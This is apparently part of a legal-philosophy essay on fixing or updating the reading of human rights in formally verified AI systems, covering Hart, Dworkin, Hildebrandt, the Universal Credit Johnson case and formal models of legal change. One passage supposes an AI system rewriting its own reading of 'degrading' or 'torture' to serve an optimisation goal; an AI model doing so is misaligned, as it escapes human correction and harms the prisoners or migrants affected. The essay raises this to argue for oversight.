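Engineers could decide to keep one reading of a right permanently, whatever the courts rule later. The gap between the system's certificate and the law would then be deliberate rather than the result of neglect. Lawyers and philosophers have given strong reasons against fixing the law's meaning in this way, and some strong reasons in favour, though few of them were considering verified AI systems.

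### People outside the current reading

At any time, an interpreter's reading leaves out some people whom a later reading will protect. Until *Goodwin* in 2002, trans people in Britain had no right under the Convention to legal recognition of their gender. In 1985 the Human Rights Committee rejected a Finnish conscientious objector's complaint because it found no right to conscientious objection in the Covenant. A specification that fixed either reading would still exclude these people today. Their best hope may be to persuade an interpreter to change the reading, which they cannot do once it is fixed.

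A defender of fixing the reading can answer that readings also narrow, and that a border system still using the 2019 reading of Article 3 would protect people like the four Cubans. Fixing therefore protects some people and fails others, and nobody knows which way the next ruling will go. But a change could help or hurt people the current reading protects, while people it leaves out have nothing to lose. Fixing the reading keeps protected people from losing their protection at the expense of those who might have gained it.

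### Cases nobody foresaw

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a ban on vehicles in a park to show why no rule settles every case in advance. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he supposes that the lawmakers were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The lawmakers never decided whether the child's fun should give way to peace and quiet, because the question had not occurred to them. Hart attributed this to two human handicaps, that we cannot foresee every combination of facts and that our own aims are partly unsettled until a case comes up. Somebody therefore has to make a fresh choice at the edges of a rule. Hart called this property of rules their open texture.

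Lawmakers can avoid the choice by freezing the rule's meaning. They pick some features of the plain cases, such as wheels and a motor, and treat everything that has them as a vehicle, whatever the consequences. Hart accepted that this makes a rule more predictable, but objected that it settles questions "in the dark", before they have arisen and people can answer them sensibly. Freezing today's reading of human rights in an AI specification has the same benefit and the same drawback.

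Hart took the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, whose version goes deeper. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes Waismann's examples from 1945. If the cat next door grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, past use of the word "cat" would not determine whether it was still a cat. Waismann thought the same of a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. He distinguished this from vagueness, which people can remove with a more accurate rule, such as calling a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. No such rule can remove open texture, because nobody can foresee every case that might raise a doubt.

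The limit of three square metres per prisoner makes clear how little space is too little. That kind of precision would not help decide whether a strip search is degrading when a machine conducts it and no person sees the prisoner or the images. In the Court's cases on strip searches, guards were present, and what they said and did mattered. A prisoner might feel less shame in front of a machine, or might feel handled like an object, which is what troubled the judges in *Tyrer*. A specification that defined a degrading search by the guards' conduct would allow the machine's search, even though nobody had considered whether it should.

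Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, warns against stretching Hart's idea of open texture to cover Waismann's stricter one. Lawmakers can ignore some of Waismann's cases, such as the gigantic cat, but others like them do happen. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn on the word "mother", which was not vague until technology made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. A specification that used the word before then would not have settled which of the three women it meant.

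Lon Fuller debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart thought a rule has a core of clear applications and an uncertain fringe, while Fuller insisted that a rule's language alone never determines a legal outcome. Fuller imagined that local patriots wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but few people would think the ban was meant for it. If Fuller was right, a frozen encoding can give the wrong result in the clearest cases as well as in uncertain ones.

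Hart gave the best reply, which is that some rules work well even though lawmakers cannot foresee the circumstances in which they will apply. His crudest example was the rule against killing. People kill each other in very different situations, but hardly anything about a situation makes us care less that someone has died. The exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly simple, so a lawmaker can forbid killing in advance without deciding blindly. The same seems true of giving someone electric shocks to extract a confession. It seems much less true of "degrading treatment", where the severity test makes almost every circumstance relevant. Open texture is therefore a good reason not to fix the whole of Article 3, but that reason has little force against fixing a hard core of it.

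### Concept and conception

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected on different grounds. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagined a father who tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but if a child later persuades him that one of them was wrong, he can say that his instruction covered the new view all along, because he had given them the concept of fairness and not his own conception of it. Dworkin read the American ban on cruel and unusual punishments the same way. The people who enacted it accepted the death penalty, but in his view they enacted the concept of cruelty, so later judges have to ask what really is cruel.

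Article 3 fits the distinction between a concept and a conception well. Samuel Hoare, the British delegate, in effect asked for a conception when he sought detailed definitions, but the negotiators adopted "degrading treatment" instead. If the states agreed on a concept, engineers who encode one conception of it have replaced what the states agreed on. With a qualified right such as the one in Article 8, the engineers would also fix how much the public interest may weigh against the individual.

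One answer to Dworkin is that nobody can act on a bare concept. A prison governor deciding how many people to put in a cell needs a view about how much space is enough, as did the judges in *Muršić*. Encoding a conception is therefore no loss in itself, because somebody always applies one. But when a prisoner says that three square metres is degrading in a cell with no window, the governor can understand that the complaint is about degradation and that his rule may be wrong. A verifier compares the system's behaviour with a formula, so if the formula mentions only floor area, the verifier can't take the missing window into account.

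### A judge who must give reasons

In *Code-Driven Law*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2020) makes the most direct case against fixing law in software. She uses the title phrase for legal norms or policies that somebody has written as computer code. A computer needs formal rules whose terms each have one clear meaning, so whoever turns a legal text into code has to remove its ambiguity, and that means interpreting it. Ordinarily a legislature enacts a rule, officials apply it, and a court has the last word on what it means. When the rule is code, all of this happens at once, when the code is written. She concludes that such code "freezes the future" because it cannot adapt to circumstances its writers did not foresee.

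Hildebrandt considers two ways to keep coded rules up to date. Programmers can add rules for more circumstances, but the decision trees become enormous and still lag behind events. They can also feed in the output of a machine-learning system that keeps training on new data. She objects that somebody must still specify in advance what the code does with that output, for example the fraud score at which a benefit stops. This objection is less convincing than the first, because a fixed cut-off on a changing score can produce changing decisions. She has shown that one part of the system stays fixed, but not that the reading does.

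Hildebrandt considers the ambiguity of legal language useful because it lets people argue for a different reading. In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law* she writes that law should stabilise meaning without petrifying it. A court hears both sides, ends the dispute and justifies the result, and a later litigant can reopen the question. An account of how a program reached its output cannot replace this process, because explaining a decision does not justify it. A judge's bad temper, for example, might explain a judgment but could never justify it. She cites a 2020 ruling in which a court in The Hague found that a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud violated Article 8 of the Convention. The court quoted official advice that an authority relying on a self-learning system cannot properly give reasons for its decisions.

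The British cases on transgender people show the value of giving reasons. Each time the applicants lost, the dissenting judges published arguments for the result that the Court eventually reached in *Goodwin*. A certificate contains a proof that every prisoner has three square metres, but no reason for choosing three instead of four, so a prisoner who disagrees has no argument to rebut.

Zsolt Ződi and Mátyás Bódig (2025) replied to this school of thought in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, published in the *Cambridge Law Journal*. They discuss Hildebrandt together with Roger Brownsword and William Lucy, who has announced the "death of law". They call their assessment sympathetic, but think that these writers exaggerate how new the situation is. Modern states already issue many detailed technical rules, for instance on fire alarms, which tell people in advance exactly what to do and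 leave little to argue about in court. Code continues that practice, and it does not remove human responsibility. In an example of Brownsword's, a golf club that used to penalise players for driving off the path buys carts that cannot leave it. The duty to follow a rule then passes from the players to whoever sets up the carts.

Ződi and Bódig are right that responsibility moves to designers and owners, which gives people someone to sue. Their comparison with technical rules is less helpful for human rights. Experts supply most of a fire-alarm standard's content before anyone installs an alarm, whereas nearly all of Article 3's content has come from disputes. Ződi and Bódig also explicitly set aside the risks to freedom and contestation, so they do not try to refute the part of Hildebrandt's argument that matters most here. They concede that courts lose some influence over how the law develops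 where code makes violations almost impossible. For instance, the Human Rights Committee could not have decided *Yoon and Choi* if a system had made it impossible to refuse military service.

Acorroni (2025), in *From codex to code*, also rejects a sharp opposition between code and legal text, and thinks designers can and should make code auditable and responsive to the law. Hildebrandt would probably agree. She proposes "legal protection by design", which includes an effective right to appeal to an independent court. She accepts that people can challenge automated decisions for as long as the rule of law holds, but she worries that too many challenges would tempt legislatures to restrict them.

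### Universal Credit and the early payday

British claimants have already challenged a legal rule that a computer system applied. Universal Credit is a benefit for people with low incomes, in or out of work, and the Department for Work and Pensions calculates it automatically each month. Each claimant's monthly assessment period starts on the day of the month when they first claimed. Under regulation 54, the department bases the calculation on the earnings the claimant actually received in that period. But many employers pay staff on the last day of the month, or earlier if that day falls on a weekend or bank holiday. Some claimants therefore seemed to have two salaries in one period and none in the next.

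The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) describes what happened to four single mothers who took the department to court. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month and had claimed on 31 August 2017. Parents on Universal Credit may earn a certain amount each period before their benefit falls, but they lose this allowance in a period with no recorded salary. Someone with her dates would have lost four allowances of £192 in 2018. Since the benefit falls by 63 pence for each pound earned above the allowance, that came to about £484. Claire Woods, another of the mothers, received £64 in one month and more than £1,000 in several others, and she turned down a promotion because of the problem.

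The government's wish to automate the benefit influenced how the judges read the regulation. A lower court had held that earnings "based on" the amounts received need not equal those amounts, so the department could adjust for an early payday. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because the regulations were meant for a calculation a computer could do without an official's judgement.

The system's design was also the department's main excuse for leaving the problem alone. One of its witnesses said that engineers would have to rebuild the calculator from scratch, at a cost of at least £7.35 million, and that an official would need about an hour and a half to correct a single case by hand. Lady Justice Rose did not believe that the program was incapable of handling a solution, because anyone can work out years ahead which paydays will fall on a weekend, and the department had amended the regulations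 many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". The same problem may have affected 85,000 claimants. All three judges held that the department's refusal to solve it was irrational.

The Court of Appeal decided the case on irrationality, a ground of ordinary administrative law, rather than on human rights. The claimants had also alleged discrimination under Article 14 of the Convention, but the court did not need to decide that point. Lord Justice Underhill stressed that the case depended on its own very particular circumstances.

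Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, describes the department's arguments as close to "computer says no". The government did not appeal. According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, a minister laid new regulations on 20 October 2020 that let officials move a payment into a different assessment period. Some decisions still went wrong. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), the Upper Tribunal set aside as unlawful four decisions from 2020 about one claimant, two of which the department had made after the Court of Appeal's judgment.

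The software followed regulation 54 as the judges themselves read it, and the fault lay in the regulation. The software did not prevent the department from changing its rules, but the cost of changing the software gave officials an argument for keeping a rule that they admitted was arbitrary in these cases. If engineers had formally verified the system, the department could also have cited the cost of a new proof.

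The case also gives some support to Hildebrandt's critics, because four people with little money challenged an automated rule and won, though it took them more than two years. A benefits office can still recalculate a payment then, but a government that has sent someone to a country where they face torture may be unable to undo it.

### A certificate for yesterday's rule

Ms Johnson had no certificate saying that her payments respected her rights. A verified system would come with one, which could itself cause harm. People rely on certificates because they cannot check the proofs themselves. Most readers would take "compliant with Article 3" to mean that the system complies with Article 3 itself, even if the Court's later rulings had changed what the article requires. Hildebrandt notes a similar risk with COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Judges are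 free to disagree with its scores, but the apparent objectivity of computing may sway them. Similarly, a prison official holding a certificate might dismiss a complaint that he would otherwise have investigated.

The company could avoid misleading readers by naming the interpreter and the date on the certificate, for example "complies with the European Court's reading as of 1 March 2025". An assurance of three square metres per prisoner is worth having even if the Court later requires four. But readers would still have to find out whether the Court had ruled since, which is hard for prisoners. The date might not protect the operator either, since an interpreter may apply a new reading to earlier conduct, as the Human Rights Committee did in *Judge*.

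### The case for a fixed reading

Outcomes like Canada's in *Judge* are one reason why states and companies want fixed readings. Hart thought that every legal system needs some rules that people can safely apply to themselves without asking an official. An architect designing a prison to last forty years can work with a minimum floor area, but not with a promise that judges will look at all the circumstances. People can also read a fixed rule, work out whom it will hurt and object before the system goes into use, which they can't do with a judgment that a court has yet to write. Even in *Johnson*, Lord Justice Underhill accepted that a system as complex as Universal Credit may need bright lines, and that courts should tolerate some very hard results.

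Another argument for fixing a reading is that it would treat people equally over time. Mr Rees and Ms Goodwin made much the same complaint about the same country's law, and only she won, which looks unfair. But Judge Martens's two grounds for overruling *Rees* suggest that a fixed reading is the wrong remedy. If *Rees* was wrong from the start, repeating it in 2002 would have wronged Ms Goodwin as well. If it was right at the time and conditions had since changed, the two cases were not alike. The equality argument is stronger against small or frequent changes, where two people might get different answers in the same month because one asked after an update.

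The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster supplied a stronger argument in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), a study of precommitment, in which people bind themselves now because they expect to choose badly later. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will make him steer towards the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship is past. A society might likewise forbid torture in calm times because it expects to find excuses for it after a terrorist attack. The Convention already does this with the words of Article 3, which no state may suspend even in war. But governments can still press judges to read those words narrowly, as many did over migration in 2025 and 2026. A machine that keeps the old reading would not be affected by such pressure.

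Precommitment may fit machines better than it fits constitutions. For Elster, a person binds himself only by setting up a causal process in the outside world, as Ulysses did with the ropes. A mere resolution does not count. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron pointed out in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that constitutional rights work through judges, who decide later what the constraint means, so a people that adopts a bill of rights has handed a decision to someone else. A verified specification that could not be changed would constrain a machine directly, as the ropes constrained Ulysses.

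A fixed reading might also protect people if someone captures the interpreter. A government that fills a court with loyal judges can obtain a new reading without altering a word of the treaty, but their rulings would not change a fixed encoding. However, the encoding would also preserve a reading that somebody had captured before the engineers started work. The engineers would also become targets for capture, since they decide what the formula contains. And a government strong enough to control a court could probably order a company to replace its software, though it would at least have to do so openly, which is harder than waiting for a quiet change in the case law. Hildebrandt doubts that self-binding is the right kind of protection. She would rather rely on independent institutions with the power to push back, because they do not depend on the goodwill of whoever builds or uses the software.

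### When people reasonably disagree

Waldron's main objection to precommitment is that Ulysses had no real doubt about what was right, whereas citizens who argue about rights disagree in good faith and are mostly clear-headed. Ulysses knew in advance that the song would cloud his judgement and that the rocks would kill him. Waldron imagines a woman torn between religious faith and doubt who, during a period of belief, locks away her books on religion and gives a friend the key. Later she thinks again and asks for the key back. If the friend refuses, he is taking one side in her unfinished argument with herself rather than saving her from a moment of weakness.

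The judges in *Sheffield and Horsham* split eleven to nine over the same evidence, and nobody suggested that either side was irrational. An engineer who had permanently fixed the majority's reading would have ended a reasonable disagreement in favour of the side that happened to have two more votes, and would also have bound people who were children at the time. Elster accepted in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that those who write constitutions often bind others rather than themselves.

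Supporters of precommitment can reply that some changes of mind do come from panic, and that people in a panic seldom recognise it. That is true, but it better supports making changes slow than making them impossible. Elster discussed delays and special majorities for this purpose. Waldron's objection also counts against strong courts, as in the dispute over the living instrument, although judges can at least change their minds. His objection seems decisive against permanently fixing a reading that people still reasonably disagree about. It has much less force against a permanent ban on electric shocks during questioning, where the temptation to make exceptions does tend to come with fear.

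### Two claims that sound alike

People who favour fixed rules for AI systems may be claiming either that the meaning of a right should stay the same or that a machine should be unable to change its reading of a right by itself. Someone can accept the second claim and reject the first, and the arguments for each are different.

The risk that a system free to reinterpret "torture" might reason its way to permitting it is a reason to deny the system that freedom, but not a reason to keep applying the Court's 2026 reading in 2046. The losses described above count only against keeping the meaning fixed. A trans woman in 1998 needed somebody with authority to reconsider the law. It would not have mattered to her if the register's software couldn't do so, as long as its operators updated it after the ruling.

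There are good reasons not to let an AI system change its own reading of a right. An allocation system told to house as many prisoners as possible can house more under a loose reading of "degrading" than under a strict one, so any new reading it produced would be suspect. Judges who change a reading hear both sides, publish their reasons and face dissents from their colleagues, while a system that adjusts its own rule does none of this. A proof that the system obeys its rule also means little if the system can rewrite the rule.

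If today's reading is fixed, the machine will keep applying its rule in cases that anyone can see are absurd. It will turn Fuller's memorial truck away at the gate until a person intervenes. The harm depends on how quickly the people in charge act, and in the Universal Credit case they did not act until a court made them. The software could not revise its reading of regulation 54, and none of the judges suggested that it should have been able to. They ruled against the minister, who could have changed the rule but had refused.

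## How have computer scientists encoded law that changes?

When officials do want to follow a new ruling, somebody has to change the formal rules without breaking the rest of the system. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, mostly with statutes. Their methods differ in what an engineer has to edit when the law changes and whether the edit can affect decisions people have already made.

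### Good character and other blanks

In the summer of 1983 a student named Fariba Sadri spent two months translating most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without a lawyer's help. She was working with a group at Imperial College London. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe the result, which came to about 500 rules. They used a form of Prolog, a programming language in which each rule states a conclusion and the conditions for it. In simplified notation, the Act's first rule looks like this:

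```
Citizen(x) from date d if
  BornInUK(x, d)
  and d is 1 January 1983 or later
  and on date d a parent of x is
    a British citizen or settled in the UK
```

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions. It looks up what it can and asks the user for the rest, such as where Peter was born and who his father is.

The Act also uses expressions such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them, and Sergot and colleagues left them undefined. They assumed that such a condition was met and gave a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character." They treated ministerial discretion similarly. One section lets the Home Secretary read "twelve months" as "six years" in special circumstances, so they wrote a second rule that applies only if the Home Secretary has decided to do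 so.

"Good character" is an open predicate here, meaning a term in a formal rule whose meaning an interpreter supplies and can later change. If the courts became stricter about character, nobody would have to change the 500 rules. This works well for nationality because most of the Act depends on dates, places and parentage, and vague terms appear only at the lowest level of detail. Article 3 of the European Convention consists almost entirely of vague terms. A program written in the same style would have to ask the user whether the treatment was degrading, and its output would only repeat the user's answer.

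Changing the rules themselves was harder. The team worked through the Act in order, and later sections repeatedly required changes to the rules they had already written, as an amendment would. To cover children born after a parent's death, they only had to add a few rules. But another section makes a child legitimate if the parents marry later, and under the Act a man is the father only of his legitimate children. Whether someone counted as a parent therefore depended on the date, and the team had to revise every rule that mentioned parents. Sergot and colleagues wrote that the difficulty of a change was "largely a matter of luck", because it depended on whether they had happened to choose a convenient predicate at the start.

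The group had picked the British Nationality Act partly because it was too new to have any case law. Its later projects included part of the Immigration Act 1971, a company pension scheme and government grants to industry, none of which is a human rights instrument. COHUBICOL's 2022 assessment, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, describes the original program as a proof of concept.

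### Which rule has to go?

An engineer can add rules freely as long as they don't contradict the old ones. Belief revision, a branch of logic, studies what to give up when they do. Its standard theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes in legal codes. Tamargo et al. (2021) list the three changes that Alchourrón and Makinson distinguished: enlarging a code with a new norm, amending it when the new norm conflicts with old ones, and derogation, which removes a norm together with whatever implies it. In AGM these became expansion, revision and contraction.

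In *Normative Change*, Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) give an example in which two rules are already in force when the legislature enacts a third.

1. Brasília is the capital of Brazil.
2. The federal administration must be in the capital.
3. The federal administration must be in Rio de Janeiro.

Expansion adds a rule without removing any. It would be enough if the legislature had ruled only that the supreme court must also sit in the capital. But adding rule 3 to the other two would require the administration to be in two cities at once.

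To accommodate rule 3, the legislature has to remove the requirement that the administration be in Brasília. This removal, called a contraction, is awkward because nobody enacted the requirement itself. The requirement follows from rules 1 and 2 together, so the legislature has to remove at least one of them.

Revision combines the two operations. If K is the code, p the new rule, ÷ contraction and + expansion, then revising K by p means:

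K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To add a statement p, AGM first removes enough of the code that it no longer implies the opposite of p, and then adds p. This has three possible results in the Brazilian example. Brazil could keep only rule 1, so that Brasília remains the capital while the administration sits elsewhere. It could keep only rule 2 and leave the capital unnamed, although naming any city but Rio would bring the contradiction back. Or it could drop both rules. AGM includes a selection function that picks the best candidates, but people have to supply the preferences it uses.

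*Goodwin* can be set out in the same way. The old reading contained two rules, that legal sex is sex at birth and that only a man and a woman may marry. Together they implied that Christine Goodwin could not marry a man, and in 2002 the European Court rejected that conclusion. It could have dropped the requirement that spouses be of opposite sexes, but it changed the definition of sex instead. Either change would have removed the contradiction, and the judges could choose between them only on the basis of their view of the right.

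Maranhão and colleagues also apply this kind of analysis to constitutional rights. Suppose that police with a search order may examine a suspect's property, but need a separate order to intercept communications. Messages stored on a phone seem to be both property and communications. A high court in Brazil treated them as communications in 2014, then as stored data, which counts as property, in 2016. Germany's Constitutional Court also allowed access under the search rules. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Riley v. California* (2014) by making an exception for phones. The analysis clearly sets out the choices open to a court, but it was done after the courts had chosen, so it is not evidence that the method could have predicted their decisions.

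The most useful point in *Normative Change* for someone writing a specification today may be that two codes with exactly the same consequences can respond differently to the same amendment. Suppose one prison specification has two rules, that every prisoner must have the minimum area and that the minimum is three square metres. A second specification has both rules and a third, that nobody may have less than three square metres. A verifier would find no difference between them. But if the Court lowered the minimum to 2.5 and the engineers updated the definition, the first specification would require only 2.5 square metres, while the second would still require three.

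Another difficulty is AGM's assumption that someone who removes a statement and later restores it recovers everything they believed before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then confirms that she did have a child. The assumption implies that the reader should again believe she had both a son and a daughter, but the source confirmed only that she had a child. Likewise, a court that revives a general principle does not necessarily revive every specific duty that earlier judges drew from it.

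AGM also does not explicitly represent time. Revision produces a new code that does not record when the old rule applied or what people did under it.

### Ending a rule and undoing it

Lawyers distinguish between abrogation, which usually ends a rule for the future but leaves its past effects in place, and annulment, which removes both the rule and its past effects. In *Changing Legal Systems*, a 2008 workshop paper, Governatori and Rotolo devised a logic that can express both.

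Some computer scientists started from defeasible logic, in which an ordinary rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. One of their examples is the garden-watering restrictions in South East Queensland in 2007. The general rule banned watering, but a stronger rule permitted odd-numbered houses to water on Tuesdays. If two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, neither conclusion follows. The Belarus judgments would suit this form, because an engineer could leave the 2019 rule on removals unchanged and add a stronger rule for removals to a state that is instrumentalising migration.

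Governatori and Rotolo then added two time lines. One records when each rule is in force. The other records successive versions of the whole legal system, so that a user can see how the law as it stood on different dates treats the same event. In their invented tax law, people whose income passes $100,000 by the end of January face a top rate of 50 per cent, until an amendment of 15 February reduces it to 30 per cent. An employee already over the threshold faces the 50 per cent rate if she files her return on 20 January, but the 30 per cent rate if she files after the amendment.

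The same device can represent the dispute in *Judge v. Canada*, where Canada wanted the Human Rights Committee to assess a 1998 deportation by that year's interpretation of the law. The deportation was permitted under the 1998 version but is a violation under the 2003 version. A system that stored both versions could give an operator both answers, which a certificate with a single date cannot do.

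Annulment becomes complicated when other conclusions depend on the annulled rule. Governatori and Rotolo work through a case with four rules, labelled only by letters. An invented law on foreign prisoners has the same shape:

1. If another country wants the prisoner, the state may remove him.
2. If the state may remove him and he might abscond, it may hold him for removal.
3. If it may hold him for removal, it may keep him in custody.
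4. If he is serving a sentence, it may keep him in custody.

The prisoner is wanted abroad, might abscond and is serving a sentence, so all the conclusions follow. If a court abrogates rule 1, a removal order that officials have already made can remain in force. Abrogation would usually be the wrong way to encode a human rights ruling, since a court that finds removals unlawful wants to stop those already ordered. If the court annuls rule 1, the state loses both the power to remove him and the power to hold him for removal. But it may still keep him in custody, because rule 4 independently supports that conclusion.

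Annulling one of the four rules in Governatori and Rotolo's example took eight additional rules. Most of them mark which conclusions depended on the annulled rule, so that only those conclusions are removed. A program can generate such rules, but an engineer who later reads the specification will have trouble finding the law in it. Alchourrón had a related objection to defeasible logics in general. He thought they obscure the fact that somebody has revised the premises.

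Defeasible logic is designed so that a new premise can overturn an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. If a company had proved that its 2019 rules never permit a certain kind of removal, the new exception for instrumentalised migration could therefore invalidate the proof, even though nobody had edited the old rules.

Governatori and Rotolo at first argued that belief revision could not cope with retroactive changes. Rotolo softened this view in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (2010), finding that ideas from belief revision can, under some restrictions, capture significant aspects of annulment and abrogation. Maranhão and colleagues think AGM belief revision better describes which rules belong to the system, while the defeasible approach better describes which of those rules have effects. This distinction also seems right for interpretations of human rights,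 because a court can change an interpretation without settling what happens to earlier decisions. The 2008 paper does not test its logic on a human rights treaty.

### The crocodile and the assistance dog

These methods begin with a list of rules, but much of what human rights mean comes from judgments about particular people. The philosopher John Horty developed the reason model, a formal account of how past cases constrain later ones, and he sets out his theory of precedent in a book (Horty 2025). *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins 2026) explains the model with a discrimination case about animals on aeroplanes.

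The model describes a case by its factors (facts that favour one side or the other), its outcome and the court's reason for that outcome. In the first case, an airline refused to let a passenger bring his pet crocodile on board. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage, which favoured the passenger. It was also a safety or hygiene risk, which favoured the airline. The court found for the airline because of the risk, and so gave the risk priority over the restraint.

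The next passenger has a dog that is restrained and poses a risk, but is also an assistance animal. The court can find for her on the ground that she needs the dog's assistance. This is called distinguishing, because the court relies on a factor that was absent from the crocodile case and leaves the earlier priority unchanged. The court cannot find for her on the ground that the dog is restrained, because the first court held that the risk outweighs the restraint.

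Now suppose a third passenger has an ordinary pet dog, restrained and posing a risk, and the judges think the crocodile case was wrong. They find for him because the dog is on a leash. The three decisions give these priorities, with the stronger factor on the right:

```
Crocodile:       restrained < risk
Assistance dog:  risk < assistance animal
Pet dog:         risk < restrained
```

The first and third lines contradict each other. In the reason model, a decision is permissible only if adding it leaves the set of cases consistent, so the third decision is not permissible. This is why the model does not cover overruling. If an engineer adds the decision anyway, the model cannot determine which decisions are permissible in the next case, because its definition of a permissible decision assumes that the existing cases are consistent.

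*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) extends a formal model of precedent to include courts and dates. A precedent can lose its binding force if a court with the power to overrule it does so, or if the court that decided it had disregarded a binding precedent. Engineers could therefore record an overruling once it has happened, but judges would still have to decide whether to overrule.

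The reason model fits some of the Strasbourg Court's changes well. In the Belarus cases, the judges distinguished *Ilias and Ahmed* by relying on a new factor in the governments' favour, the instrumentalisation of migration, so the priorities from *Ilias and Ahmed* are consistent with those from the Belarus cases.

*Goodwin* is harder to classify. If the factors describe only the applicant and her treatment, the court overruled *Rees*, which the model does not allow. If the international trend towards recognition also counts as a factor, the court only distinguished *Rees*. An engineer could bring the whole living instrument doctrine into the model by listing the state of society among the facts of each case. But old decisions would then hardly constrain the court, because something about society has always changed since the last judgment and the court could treat that change as a new factor.

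Judges can also avoid a precedent by narrowing it. A later court might say that the crocodile case depended on the animal being a crocodile, although the first court mentioned only the risk. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. He shows that if courts may do it without limit, the reasons given in a case no longer bind later courts, and only its facts and outcome do. He would treat the practice as a constrained form of overruling, and he looks for further limits on it. Later judges may therefore attribute different priorities to a judgment than the ones an engineer took from it when writing a specification.

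His airline dispute is invented, so it shows how the model would handle a discrimination claim but does not test the model against a human rights court's decisions.

### Exceptions in Catala

Some governments now want to publish rules in a form that computers can run. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver sorts such projects into three stages by how deeply they could affect law, from adding searchable labels to legal documents to enacting laws as code. He places Catala, a programming language for legislation, in the last stage with other purpose-built languages.

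In Catala, a programming language from 2021, programmers write each piece of code next to the passage of law it implements, so they know which code to look at when parliament amends an article. The language also follows the way lawyers draft, with a general rule first and the exceptions after it. The program uses the general rule unless an exception applies, in which case the exception replaces it. If two exceptions apply and nobody has said which one takes priority, the program stops and reports a conflict.

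The Polish case about the Belarusian border shows why this is useful. Suppose the general rule allows a removal only after officials have checked the asylum procedure in the other country. One exception drops the check when that country is instrumentalising migration, and another forbids any removal while an interim measure from the European Court is in force. Both exceptions would have applied to the first Afghan applicant on 20 October 2021. If the programmers had forgotten to rank them, a Catala program would have halted on his case instead of applying one without warning, and a person would have had to decide.

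Catala's developers tried it on French family benefits and used a proof assistant to show that core steps in translating Catala into ordinary code are correct. Benefits law suits the language because it consists largely of detailed written rules that legislators amend openly. Human rights treaties contain less detailed rules, and their meaning can change without an amendment. The words of Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights have stayed the same since 1950, so programmers would have to put their code next to passages from judgments and decide for themselves which sentence of a new judgment replaces which sentence of an old one.

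### Can the translation be automatic?

Language models can draft formal rules from a legal text far faster than a student could in 1983. When a court changes the law, engineers could use these models to translate the new judgment within hours. But a translation can run without an error message and still be wrong, as Sergot's team found when they formalised the section of the Nationality Act on abandoned babies.

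Under that section, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as a citizen unless someone shows that the child does not qualify. Prolog normally treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either is British or settled in the country, so a straightforward translation denies citizenship to the children the section was meant to protect. The team noticed the problem and worked around it, but a verifier would not have caught it.

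An error rate for automatic translation also depends on what counts as a correct translation. Sergot and colleagues had to choose the date on which an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. They thought the Act meant the date of birth, but nobody knows exactly when such a baby was born, so they used the date the baby was found. A language model that chose the date of birth would differ from their version and arguably be closer to the Act. Lawyers could settle that point by rereading the section. For "degrading treatment", the reference translation would be someone's reading of the case law on a particular date, and a new judgment could make it wrong.

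## Can a trained model keep up with changing case law?

Engineers could train a model on the judgments themselves, instead of translating them into rules, and retrain it as new judgments appear. Researchers have experimented with training models on European Court judgments since 2016. Most have trained models to predict whether the Court would find a violation, because a prediction is easier to score than an understanding of the right.

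### Facts written by the Court

In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues tested whether a program could predict the Court's rulings in 584 cases on Articles 3, 6 and 8. The Court had found a violation in half of them, so random guesses would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The program counted words and short phrases, grouped related phrases into topics, and learned which of these went with a violation. The team trained it on nine tenths of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on every case. The best version was right 79 per cent of the time on average.

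The most useful part of a judgment for prediction was the section on the circumstances of the case, which gave 76 per cent accuracy by itself. But the Court writes that section and publishes it together with the verdict. Judges have more reason to mention a cell's open toilet if they have decided that the cell was degrading. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the wording might be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". They answered that the Court mostly takes its facts from national courts and that the parties rarely dispute them. This makes factual errors unlikely, but the Court still chooses which undisputed facts to include, and a program can pick up on that choice.

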